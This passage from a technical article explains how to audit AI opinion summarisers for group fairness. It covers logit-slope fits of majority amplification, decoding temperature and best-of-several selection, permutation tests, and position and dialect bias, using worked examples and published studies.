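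On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between summary and source was 0.14 for human summaries, 0.17 for GPT-4, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for CopyCat, an older summariser. Some distance is unavoidable in a short text. If a neutral summariser drew five clearly positive or negative sentences from a source that was 80% positive, the average distance would be 0.13. GPT-4's 0.17 is not far above that. The human summaries are also a slightly odd benchmark, because they came from professional review sites and had a section for drawbacks, which would keep them from being too positive.

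The distance doesn't show which way a summary differs from its source, so the evidence for amplification comes from Lei and colleagues' plots of summary sentiment against source sentiment. Most of their products had mainly positive reviews, so it is hard to tell whether a model exaggerates the majority view or is biased toward praise. Either tendency could turn 80% positive reviews into an 87% positive summary. For a product with only 20% positive reviews, the summary would be about 13% positive if the model exaggerates majorities and about 29% positive if it is biased toward praise.

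Lei and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested COOP, one of the older systems. It overrepresented positive reviews on Li and colleagues' balanced test set, where positive reviews were in the majority no more often than negative ones. Some of its apparent amplification is therefore probably a preference for positive reviews. Lei and colleagues suggest that this preference may come from training on mostly positive reviews. The language models that Li and colleagues tested tended to favour negative reviews.

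The findings of amplification and under-response conflict less directly than they seem to. Lei and colleagues compared different products, most of them well liked, whereas DeYoung and colleagues altered the reviews of the same film. Both scored average sentiment, which doesn't separate how much space each side gets from how strongly the summary words that side's views. The two sets of models also overlap only partly. A test to decide between the findings would need to measure each side's share of the summary and put each group in the majority and the minority equally often.

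### Separating size from preference

One way to do this is to fit a line to the *logit* of each share. The logit of a share $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is zero for a half, positive for a majority and negative for a minority, and a group with 75% is as far above zero as a group with 25% is below it. For a group A,

$$\text{logit}(\text{summary share}) = b + a \cdot \text{logit}(\text{source share})$$

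A summariser that is proportional on average has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. A slope $a$ above 1 indicates majority amplification, and a slope below 1 means that the shares move towards half. A positive $b$ indicates group-specific bias in favour of A, and a negative $b$ indicates bias against it.

*Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) uses this equation without $b$ to represent amplification in a mathematical model of how summaries influence their readers. Araújo did not fit the equation to any real summariser, but recommends estimating such relationships from controlled inputs.

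The simplest controlled inputs are mirrored sources. Suppose an auditor has plenty of responses for and against closing Mill Street. She builds one set of sources in which 75% of the responses come from supporters and another in which 25% do, using texts of similar length. Over many summaries, supporters' views make up an average of 85% of the content for the first set and 25% for the second.

The logits of the source shares are 1.10 and −1.10, and those of the summary shares are 1.73 and −1.10. The slope is the change in the second pair divided by the change in the first, and $b$ is the midpoint of the summary logits:

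$$a = \frac{1.73 + 1.10}{1.10 + 1.10} \approx 1.29 \qquad b = \frac{1.73 - 1.10}{2} \approx 0.32$$

This summariser amplifies majorities and also favours supporters. In a balanced source, supporters would get about 58% of the summary. When they are in the majority, roughly half of their ten extra points come from their size and half from the summariser favouring them.

The auditor would have found nothing wrong if they had tested only the second set of sources. Supporters wrote 25% of that source text and got 25% of the summary, because the summarizer's preference for them happened to cancel its tendency to underrepresent the minority. When opponents were the minority, they wrote 25% of the source text but got only 15% of the summary.

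Amplification makes the smallest groups lose the largest fraction of their share. With $a$ at 1.29 and no preference, a group with 25% of the source gets about 20% of the summary, or 78% of its proportional share. A group with 5% gets about 2%, which is less than half. An auditor who is worried about wheelchair users in a transport consultation should therefore test a source mix in which their share is close to the real one, and not assume that a line fitted between 25% and 75% still holds at 5%.

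Some practical points affect the fit:

- The auditor should average the shares over many summaries before taking logits, because a short summary often gives a group nothing at all, and the logit of zero is infinite.
- If units are drawn independently, about 50 ten-unit summaries at each mix give standard errors of about 0.07 to 0.08 for $a$ and $b$, which is enough to detect the effects in this example. Real summaries of one topic resemble each other, so more topics are better than more summaries of the same topic.
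- Two mixes always fit a line perfectly. Five or more would reveal a summariser that ignores small changes and then switches sides.
- Shuffling the texts keeps their order from favouring one group.

A slope below 1 is not necessarily a fault. When the larger side repeats itself, covering both sides equally can require a more even split in the summary than in the source.

### The line on political tweets

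Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, ran an experiment with almost the right design for measuring the effect of source mix. Each source contained 20 tweets about the 2016 US election, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were left-leaning. They built 100 sources at each mix and summarised them with nine small models, including versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2. GPT-3.5 split the summaries into single statements, and a classifier labelled each statement left or right.

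Their score is the left's share of the source minus its share of the summary, so subtracting the score from the source share gives the summary share needed for the line. The table shows the results for some of the models, with left-leaning tweets as group A. The slopes and intercepts are fitted to the published averages.

| Model | Left share of summary, 25% left source | 50% left source | 75% left source | $a$ | $b$ |
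|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART Base, no further training | 48% | 53% | 63% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| T5 Large, no further training | 52% | 52% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| T5 Base, no further training | 50% | 64% | 79% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 Large, no further training | 54% | 50% | 78% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| BART Base, all parameters trained | 71% | 76% | 86% | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| BART Base, small added layers trained | 36% | 55% | 76% | 0.78 | 0.26 |

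None of the nine models amplified majorities before further training. Their slopes ranged from 0.21 to 0.60, and all of them leaned left to some degree. (For GPT-2 Large the line is a poor description, since the left's share was lower in the balanced sources than in the right-leaning ones.)

Huang and colleagues found that most models were fairly proportional on balanced and left-leaning sources, but that all models underrepresented the right when it was in the majority. They took this as a sign of left-leaning bias. The line suggests that flattening explains much of this pattern. In a left-leaning source, flattening reduces the left's share of the summary and the bias partly restores it, so the result can look fair. In a right-leaning source, both reduce the right's share.

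Training on example tweet summaries changed the results. After all of BART Base's parameters were trained, its summaries were 71% left-leaning when only 25% of the source tweets were. A lean that large is hard to attribute to group size. Training only small added layers, called adapters, made BART Base's summaries much closer to proportional, but it gave T5 Small a stronger left lean than full training did. The scoring may also have raised some slopes after training, because the example summaries used stock phrases for how common a view was, and Huang and colleagues gave half weight to any sentence containing "the minority".

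### How measurement error bends the line

Huang and colleagues' classifier labelled about 92% of tweets correctly. If its errors were equally common in both directions, a perfectly proportional summariser would have a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The adapter-trained BART Base has a slope of 0.78, so it is practically proportional apart from its slight lean. Classifier error doesn't explain slopes of 0.2 to 0.6 unless the classifier was much less accurate on text written by models. At 75% accuracy, a proportional summariser's slope would be 0.47.

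The classifier also had to label every statement left or right, even bland ones. If it labeled most bland statements left, it would make the summaries look more left-leaning than they were. Huang and colleagues set aside the tweet collection's 153 neutral tweets, and running the classifier on those would show which label it tends to give neutral statements.

Errors of this sort can hide real amplification. In the Mill Street example, suppose the auditor's classifier mislabels one unit in ten on each side. The supporters' 85% appears as 78% and their 25% as 30%, so the slope falls from 1.29 to 0.96 and the amplification seems to vanish. Word matching can lower the slope much further. If 60 of every 100 words are shared and count in full for both groups, a proportional summariser would have a slope of only 0.23. Because such measures pull shares towards half, a slope above 1 is stronger evidence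 of amplification than a slope below 1 is against it.

BERTScore and BARTScore shares have a different problem, because they depend on the softmax temperature. For two groups, the logit of the summary share is the difference between the groups' similarity scores, divided by a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 would double both $a$ and $b$ even if the summaries stayed the same.

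An auditor can deal with all of these errors by first fitting the line to hand-composed test summaries, like those described earlier, for each source mix. If proportional summaries give a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.1, the auditor would compare the model's slope and intercept with those values. This would be worth doing on current models, since the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

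## How decoding temperature changes the scores

A model picks its words partly at random, so two summaries of the same source can give a group very different shares of the text, such as a fifth in one and none in the other. Changing the decoding temperature, which controls this randomness, can alter a fairness score by shifting the group's average share, or only by changing how much that share varies between summaries.

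### How temperature changes word choice

Before it writes each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a summary begins "Reviewers found the kettle" and the model has three candidates for the next word.

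| Next word | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fast" | 100% | 91% | 69% | 60% |
| "quiet" | 0% | 9% | 26% | 30% |
| "leaky" | 0% | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

At temperature zero, the complaint should in theory never appear at this point, however often someone reruns the request. In practice a little variation remains, according to Google's *Experiment with parameter values*. Temperatures above 1 make the three probabilities more equal.

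Many systems also use a setting called top-p to discard unlikely words. With top-p at 0.9, the model keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to 90% and ignores the rest. This setting would remove "leaky" at every temperature in the table, so an auditor needs to record top-p too.

Low temperatures alone can produce majority amplification. For example, a model might make a single choice between praise and a complaint for its next point, with probabilities of 80% and 20% that exactly match the source. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the chance of a complaint to 12%, and 0.3 lowers it to 1%. In the equation that relates the logits of the source and summary shares, this is a slope of $1/T$, or about 1.4 at a temperature of 0.7. Real summaries depend on many choices, and a complaint may become more likely after two sentences of praise, so the formula can't predict the size of the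 effect. But it gives a reason to expect that raising the temperature towards 1 would sometimes help the smaller group.

### A different average or a wider spread

BUR can change even if the average share doesn't. The next table uses the kettle example again, with 80% positive and 20% negative reviews. A ten-unit summary passes the 80% test if it has two or three complaints.

| Complaints in each summary | Average negative share | BUR | UER |
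|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 10% | 100% | 5.0 |
| 0, 1 or 2, equally often | 10% | 67% | 5.0 |
| Always 2 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 1, 2 or 3, equally often | 20% | 33% | 3.3 |

Greater randomness can make a biased model look better and a fair one look worse. In the first two rows, negative reviewers get half their fair share on average. A wider spread lowers BUR by a third because some summaries now pass by luck, but it also produces summaries with no complaints at all. In the last two rows, their average share is exactly fair, and a wider spread raises BUR.

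UER behaves differently because a surplus doesn't reduce it. More spread around the same average can therefore raise UER or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. If UER falls when the temperature rises, the average shares of at least some sources must also have changed.

### GPT-3.5 at four temperatures

Zhang and colleagues summarised the Claritin tweets with GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and scored the summaries by word matching. Both BUR and UER fell significantly as the temperature rose. They attribute the drop to more diverse output, which made some of the summaries fairer.

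UER fell, so spread alone can't be the explanation. The measured shares moved closer to the source shares, which could mean that GPT-3.5 included more of what the smaller group wrote. But two other changes could have had the same effect.

Differences in length may explain some of the change in scores. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the summary at temperature 0 is unfair and has two sentences and 35 words, while the one at temperature 1 is fair and has four sentences and 60 words. They did not hold length fixed here, although length alone affected scores in their separate test of summaries with one, three and five sentences. The longer summary doesn't seem to represent the men much better. It mentions that people need Claritin, as one man had tweeted, but the sneezing and red eyes it adds come from a woman's tweet about her cat allergy, and it still omits the men's jokes about Claritin-D.

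Temperature can also change the scores through vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues report that higher temperatures produce more words that do not appear in the source, which word matching does not count. For example, a summary of a balanced source might contain 50 words that occur in both men's and women's tweets and 40 that occur only in men's. If shared words count in full for both groups, women get 50 of 140 counts, or 36%, and the summary fails. If 20 of the men-only words are replaced with synonyms that appear in none of the tweets, women get 50 of 120 counts, or 42%. The summary then passes with a lower UER, although it still contains no words found only in women's tweets.

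Annotators also rated the quality of 20 summaries at each temperature, on the same scales as in the length test.

| Temperature | Readability and fluency | Coherence | Share with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 4.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 4.35 | 4.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 0.40 |

Coherence fell steadily, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that users must trade quality against fairness. The trends in readability and factual errors are less clear, since readability recovered at temperature 1 and factual errors returned to their starting rate. Error rates of 0.40 and 0.55 correspond to eight and eleven of 20 summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

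This trade-off may no longer apply. In a check on their comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues had five models from 2026 summarise 120 sources at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Readers preferred the human summary for coherence 42%, 45% and 42% of the time, so the models wrote about as coherently at 0.7 as at 0. For informativeness, readers preferred the human summary 71%, 70% and 70% of the time. Prompt wording mattered more. When Liu and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a single sentence, the share of readers' choices that favoured the human summary rose from 42% to 50% for coherence and from 68% to 74% for faithfulness. They set top-p to 0.95 whenever they raised the temperature, which would have removed some of the strangest word choices. They did not measure how much of each summary went to different groups, so their results show only that raising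 the temperature within this range no longer lowers quality much.

Zhang and colleagues tested temperature on only one model, one dataset and one attribution method, the same ones they used in their length test. Their result justifies recording the temperature in an audit, but it is too narrow to justify raising the temperature in the hope of fairer summaries.

### Several summaries of each source

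A better test would be to generate several summaries of each source at every temperature, all with the same number of content units so that length can't affect the comparison. The auditor can then separate the variation that comes from rerunning the model on the same source from the variation between sources that persists however often the model runs.

Suppose an auditor has 40 consultation topics on which opponents wrote 20% of the responses, and generates five ten-unit summaries of each. Among summaries of the same topic, the opponents' share has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The 40 topic averages have a standard deviation of 8 points. Part of that 8 is leftover randomness, because an average of only five summaries is still imprecise. Subtracting it gives

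$$\text{variance between topics} = 8^2 - \frac{12^2}{5} \approx 35$$

or a standard deviation of about 6 points. Some topics therefore consistently give opponents less than others do, which may be worth investigating, but most of the variation a user would see comes from the luck of a single run. With one summary per topic, the auditor could not have told the two apart.

The comparison between temperatures should use the same topics at each setting. If all topics respond to temperature in the same way, the difference in the opponents' average share then has a standard error of 1.2 points with five summaries per topic, compared with 2.7 points with one. The five summaries of a topic aren't independent evidence about consultations in general, though. Treating all 200 summaries as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points for the average share at one temperature, when the true figure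 is about 1.3.

The order of the source texts also causes variation. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each film's reviews 100 times and summarised every version, but to save money they used only ten orders of 100 inputs with GPT-4. The order noticeably affected the sentiment of most models' summaries, though it affected GPT-4's less. In summaries of medical trials, a new order could change whether the summary reported that a treatment had a significant effect. An auditor who keeps one order for all the runs may mistake its influence for a property of the topic, so reshuffling the texts for each run is safer.

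### Choosing among several summaries

Variation between summaries can also be useful. DeYoung and colleagues, who used altered film reviews to show that models respond too weakly to the source mix, tried generating five different summaries and keeping the one that best matched the source.

Most models generated five candidate summaries with diverse beam search, without raising the temperature. This method builds several summaries in parallel and penalises each for resembling the others. A classifier labelled every review as positive or negative to estimate the right balance, and another model scored the sentiment of the five candidates. The program then chose the candidate closest to that balance. GPT-4 could not be run this way, so its five candidates were sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

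The table compares the R² of single summaries, measured against the film's actual critic score, with that of the selected ones.

| Model | One summary | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 0.441 | 0.692 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.749 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.814 |

The weaker models improved a lot, while GPT-4 barely improved. The similarity penalty also helped, since choosing among five PRIMERA candidates generated without it raised the model's R² only to 0.685.

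Some of the gain comes from using the same model to choose the summaries and to score them, because summaries are more likely to be selected when errors in the model's sentiment scores work in their favor. In a more convincing test, two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries blind and significantly preferred the sentiment of the selected ones. The pairs came from the 20% of cases where the two summaries differed most, so the typical improvement is probably smaller.

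For medical evidence, the program could also abstain, producing no summary if none of the candidates agreed with the majority of the trials. One model abstained on 43% of the reviews and another on 9%. Abstaining makes sense when a doctor might otherwise act on a misleading summary, but a council needs to publish something about even its most divided consultations.

Choosing among several candidate summaries can greatly improve a fairness score without changing the model. Suppose a program generates five independent five-unit summaries of an 80/20 source and returns one that passes if any does. The neutral summariser's failure rate drops from 59% to 7%, and that of the model that halves the minority's chances drops from 67% to 14%. An auditor should therefore check whether a system returns its only summary or the best of several, and test it as people use it.

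An official could also use the same procedure to hide objections. If objectors wrote a fifth of the source and the official generated five neutral summaries of five units each, there would be an 86% chance that at least one contained no objections. Keeping a record of every run would make this selection easier to detect.

### Models without a temperature setting

Users can no longer set the temperature on many leading models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should omit temperature and top-p from their requests, and some values cause an error. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include a temperature, according to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many providers' models.

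Google has deprecated the temperature setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards. These models ignore it, and future generations will return an error. Ignoring the setting is more dangerous for an audit than returning an error, because someone who repeated Zhang and colleagues' test on Gemini 3.6 Flash would get four sets of summaries made in exactly the same way and might attribute any differences between them to temperature. Earlier Gemini 3 models still accepted the setting, but Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that values below 1 could cause looping or worse performance.

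Auditors can still control temperature on models with downloadable weights by running them on their own hardware. With other models, they can repeat the same request at the provider's fixed setting, which is what ordinary users get, and measure how much each group's share varies. Recent Gemini models require a separate request for each summary because Google has removed the option to ask for several answers at once. Auditors can also still reshuffle the source texts and reword the prompt.

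Providers now offer a control other than temperature, usually called reasoning effort or thinking level, that affects how much a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels from low to max. Reasoning effort is worth testing, but it is not a substitute for temperature. If a model gives minorities more space at high effort, this is probably because it worked through more of the source, not because its word choices became more random. It is also best to set the level explicitly when comparing models, because the defaults differ. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to medium, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to minimal.

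## Testing whether a group is disfavoured for reasons other than its size

Even after an audit accounts for group size, a summariser's lean towards one group may be due to chance, especially if the audit covers only a few topics. The lean may also come from another difference between the groups, such as where their texts appear in the input or how clearly they write. An auditor needs to rule out chance first and then address these other explanations.

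### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce. The auditor keeps the source and summary fixed, repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the source texts, and recalculates the gap each time. If the labels are unrelated to how well the summary covers each text, the real gap should be similar to those from the shuffled labels.

Suppose a kettle has eight reviews, and the auditor has measured how well the summary covers each one.

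| Reviews | Coverage of each review | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two negative | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.150 |
| Six positive | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.375 |

The gap is 0.225. There are 28 ways to choose which two of the eight reviews are labelled negative, and every other choice gives a smaller gap than the real labels do. Labelling the two best-covered reviews negative gives the next largest gap, 0.208 in the opposite direction. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the real one if the labels were random, is therefore 1 in 28, or about 0.036.

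A p-value of 0.036 is below the usual 5% threshold, but it is also the lowest that a summary of two negative and six positive reviews can give. With one negative and seven positive reviews, the lowest possible p-value is 0.125, so the test could never reach 5%. Testing many products separately doesn't solve the problem, because three or four in every hundred would reach 0.036 by chance.

The auditor should instead combine the products by shuffling the labels within each one and averaging the gaps. Two products like this kettle allow 784 combinations of labels, so the lowest possible p-value falls to 0.0013. For 40 products, a computer would try a few thousand random combinations. Shuffling within each product keeps that product's number of positive and negative reviews the same and prevents a product with poor coverage overall from distorting the result.

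*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes a general version of this test for comparing how a model treats two groups. It divides each gap between the groups by the gap's estimated standard error, a correction that matters when one group's scores vary more than the other's. Suppose 20 negative and 80 positive reviews have the same coverage on average, but the negative scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the positive ones 0.1. Shuffling mixes the two sets of scores, so it understates how much the average of the 20 negative scores can vary. Without the correction, the test would give a false alarm about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

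### When one sentence covers many reviews

A more serious problem with summaries is that the test can find a significant gap even when the summariser is neutral. Suppose four buyers all say that a kettle boils quickly, four others all say that it leaks, and a neutral summariser with room for one point chooses by coin toss. If quick boiling is chosen, the summary fully covers the four positive reviews and none of the negative ones. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight reviews negative, and only the real labelling and its reverse give a gap this large. The p-value is therefore 2 in 70, or 0.029, whichever point is chosen, so the test finds a significant gap every time.

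The error comes from treating the eight coverage scores as eight separate pieces of evidence when the summariser made only one choice. Counting each topic once is safer. The auditor calculates one gap per topic, positive if supporters did better and negative if opponents did, and then flips the signs at random instead of shuffling the labels. This works if the two sides repeat themselves about equally and are either the same size or alternate as the larger side in mirrored sources, because a neutral summariser is then equally likely to favour either side. The test needs at least six topics to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since six that all favour the same side give a p-value of 2 in 64, or 0.031.

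Even a tiny p-value shows only that a gap is larger than chance would produce. Finding the cause takes further comparisons.

### Unusual opinions and random groups

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compares real minorities with random groups on a larger scale than the other studies. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

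Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and rated, from one to five, how well a summary reflected them. They also rated the summary's informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymakers, and compared it with a second summary. The researchers used 3,600 of these responses to train a small language model as a judge. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, the judge predicts that person's ratings.

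The researchers used the judge to score summaries by 18 models against every opinion in the source. The models' average scores across the four ratings differed little, ranging from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. The minority gaps mentioned earlier come from 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions and concern only how well a summary represented each person. For people who thought they were in a minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. It was 0.03 to 0.04 for people whose opinions software picked out as unusual, and at most 0.002 for random groups.

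On the judge's scale, 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point rating, and 0.03 corresponds to about a quarter of a point. When the researchers looked for unusual opinions on all ten questions, the average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

The comparison with random groups is an incomplete relabelling test. A random group is as likely to do better than everyone else as worse, so the average gap over many random groups is close to zero however much they vary. The study reports that the minority gap is 34 times the random one, but this ratio is uninformative when the average is close to zero. A full test would count how often a random group has a gap of 0.03 or more.

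The researchers describe the gap as consistent across models and topics, and that consistency is better evidence. If the gap has the same direction on all ten questions, a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002. Agreement among 18 models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all summarised the same opinions.

The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its meaning depends on how the software chose the unusual opinions. It represented the meaning of each response as numbers and measured how isolated the response was from its nearest neighbours. On tariffs, it did this separately for people who expected a positive effect, people who expected a negative effect and people who were neutral, and picked the most isolated tenth of each group's responses. One of these said that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The unusual opinions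 come from all three groups, so the gap doesn't show that models disfavour either supporters or opponents of tariffs.

A neutral summariser would also represent unusual opinions less well. Suppose 300 people comment on a plan, 30 of them make the same point, and one person makes a point that nobody else does. If the summariser draws ten comments at random, the common point has about a two in three chance of being included, which would represent all 30 people, while the unique point has a one in thirty chance.

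Random groups are the wrong baseline for this effect because most of their members hold ordinary opinions. A better baseline would be summaries assembled from randomly drawn points and scored by the same judge. If unusual opinions were represented as poorly in those summaries as in the models' summaries, the gap would come from summarising itself. If they were represented better, the models would be widening the gap.

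### Two minorities and a moderately reliable judge

Believing that most people disagree with you is apparently a poor guide to whether you have written something unusual. The study's overlap figures for tariffs imply that about 110 of the 1,000 participants put themselves in the minority, that the software identified 108 as having written something unusual, and that 18 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 12 people by chance.

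Vague wording is a serious alternative explanation for the gap in the self-described minority. One member wrote that they were unsure whether the tariffs would do good or harm and that more data was needed. The researchers say many mainstream responses were similar, so this opinion was not rare. A summary of the arguments for and against tariffs may contain little that an undecided person would recognise as their own view.

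A restricted relabelling test could check whether differences in length and certainty explain a minority group's underrepresentation. The auditor would group responses by length and how certain they sound, then shuffle the minority label only within each group. If the real gap were no longer unusual compared with the gaps produced by shuffling, the models would probably be underrepresenting vague answers no matter who wrote them. If it still stood out, length and certainty could not be the whole explanation. The same approach works for any other difference the auditor can measure.

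The researchers suggest that the gap was larger on tariffs because fewer people put themselves in the minority on that question. The overlap figures are compatible with this, since they imply roughly 200 such people on the AI question, nearly twice as many as on tariffs. But the questions also differ in kind, since the tariff question has two clear sides and the AI question asks for personal experiences. A more direct test of whether scarcity matters would be to delete some minority responses to the AI question at random and summarise the rest again.

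The judge is only moderately accurate. Its representation scores correlated at 0.47 with individual people's ratings, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 when given five examples. On two questions outside its training data, about phones in schools and flexible work, the judge's correlation fell to 0.20.

Random errors of this kind matter little here because they largely cancel out over a hundred or more opinions. A systematic error would matter much more. If the judge gives low scores to unusual phrasing even when the summary includes the idea, unusual opinions will look neglected. The researchers could check for this using the 900 human responses they held back from training. They could pick out the responses about unusual opinions and see whether people rated the summaries higher than the judge predicted.

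### Which groups the models favour

DeliberationBank shows that some opinions do worse than others, but it doesn't compare groups such as women or left-leaning voters. The best evidence on those groups comes from studies that record which group each summary underrepresents.

GPT-3.5's low SOF on the Claritin tweets already suggested almost no lean between men and women. Zhang and colleagues also report that it underrepresented each gender in about 20% of its summaries. (A summary can't fail both of two groups, so these shares should add up to the 51% that failed by word matching, and the true figure is probably nearer a quarter for each.)

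Li and colleagues calculated Coverage Parity on their balanced datasets and found that summaries consistently favoured some groups. The table shows which group the 13 models overrepresented most. The last column gives the highest score the researchers could reach by choosing source sentences to make the summaries as unfair as possible.

| Dataset | Most overrepresented group | Range over 13 models | Random sentences | Deliberately unfair |
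|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative, for all 13 | 0.008–0.022 | 0.008 | 0.141 |
| MITweet, political tweets | Left-leaning, for all 13 | 0.003–0.007 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Article Bias, political news | Right-leaning for 10, centrist for 3 | 0.010–0.023 | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| SemEval, tweets about a target | In favour, for all 13 | 0.002–0.011 | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| News Stance, articles about a claim | Against, for all 13 | 0.002–0.037 | 0.001 | 0.256 |

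The leans are fairly small. The strongest is 28% of the deliberately unfair score on SemEval, and between 12% and 16% on each of the other datasets. Li and colleagues resampled their data to test whether each lean differed significantly from zero, and concluded that most models overrepresent certain groups.

The random sentences show roughly how far a summary can lean towards one group without any preference. On Amazon they favoured negative reviews by 0.008, as much as Llama 2 70B did, so that model's result is not evidence of bias. GPT-4's scores of 0.020 on Amazon and 0.033 on News Stance are harder to explain without a preference. The political tweets provide the weakest evidence of bias, because the scores are tiny and the ranking of the models depends on which entailment model is used.

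All 13 models summarised the same 300 sets of texts per dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 13 independent confirmations would be. A peculiarity of those texts would affect every model. For example, if the negative reviews happened to be more specific than the positive ones, all 13 models might have included more of their content.

The same models leaned left on political tweets and mostly right on political news. They also favoured supporters in one set of tweets and opponents in one set of news articles. These reversals also suggest that the texts are at least partly responsible, because a model with a stable political preference would be more likely to favour the same side in both. Left-leaning tweets and right-leaning articles may have been easier to summarise in these collections, and repeating the test on others would help to show whether they were.

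### Position in the input

A group can also be favoured in a summary because its texts come first in the input. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested this with tweets in three varieties of English, which they call African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Each of the 25 topics had 30 tweets from each group, so the groups were always the same size. Seven models summarised each topic in five sentences, once with the tweets shuffled and three times with them sorted by group, with a different group first each time.

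The researchers measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores as the fairness gap. The average gap was 0.04 for shuffled tweets and between 0.09 and 0.14 for sorted ones. The group whose tweets came first always had the highest average score.

Each group took each position once, so the published scores can also separate the effect of position from a lean towards a group. The table compares each group's score when it came first with its score when it didn't, averaged over the three groups. It then compares the scores of the White-aligned and African-American tweets, averaged over the three sorted orders.

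| Model | Gain from coming first | Lead of White-aligned over African-American tweets |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| BART | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Less than 0.01 | 0.05 |

PRIMERA showed a large bias when the White-aligned tweets always came first, but nearly all of it was due to the order. By contrast, Claude 3 Opus's summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American ones in every order, including shuffled, so neither size nor position explains the difference.

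The similarity score might explain the 0.05, however, because a summary in standard English will tend to resemble tweets in standard English more closely, whatever opinions it includes. Scoring the dataset's human-written summaries in the same way would show how much of the 0.05 comes from the style of the summary.

Newer models can also be sensitive to position. Cunningham and colleagues applied their speaker-by-speaker comparison to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. Human annotators checked what the study's model had extracted from the summaries for 30 speakers and judged 96% of it accurate. The scores in the next table are calculated from the study's regression coefficients for summaries that a model wrote in a single step.

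| Model | First speaker | Halfway through | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Claude Sonnet 4 represented the opening speaker more than twice as well as one halfway through. GPT-5's scores fell only slightly. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Gemma 3, both much smaller models, represented the last speakers best and left out many of those in the middle.

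These differences are large enough to create an apparent party bias if some parties usually speak later than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared the parties' predicted scores for a speaker in the middle of a debate. Left-of-centre parties still had an advantage in the Claude models' summaries, so speaking order doesn't explain that advantage.

With Phi-4, the advantage appeared only when the model summarised each speech separately before combining the results. When it summarised the whole debate at once, it omitted so many speakers that there was little left to compare. Reducing one bias can therefore make another visible, and finding no party difference in very poor summaries doesn't show that the model treats the parties equally.

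Language might also explain the party result. The summaries were less faithful to speakers who did not use English, but the party regression, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, adjusts only for speaking order. If left-of-centre speakers used English more often, that could account for some of their advantage. Adding language and speech length to the regression would be a simple check.

DeliberationBank, by contrast, found no consistent effect of position. When GPT-5 Mini and a mid-sized Qwen3 model were given 500 or 1,000 comments, people's scores did not rise or fall steadily with their place in the list. The difference from the parliamentary result may be due as much to the measure as to the models. If a model misses a comment halfway down the list, someone else has probably made the same point, so the commenter still counts as represented. A politician, however, gets credit only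 for what the summary attributes to them by name, so nobody else's speech can make up for the omission.

Reshuffling reviews or consultation responses controls for the effect of their position. A summary of a debate may need to follow the order of the speeches, so for debates it makes more sense to restrict the relabelling test to speakers at similar points in their debates.

### Texts that differ only in the group

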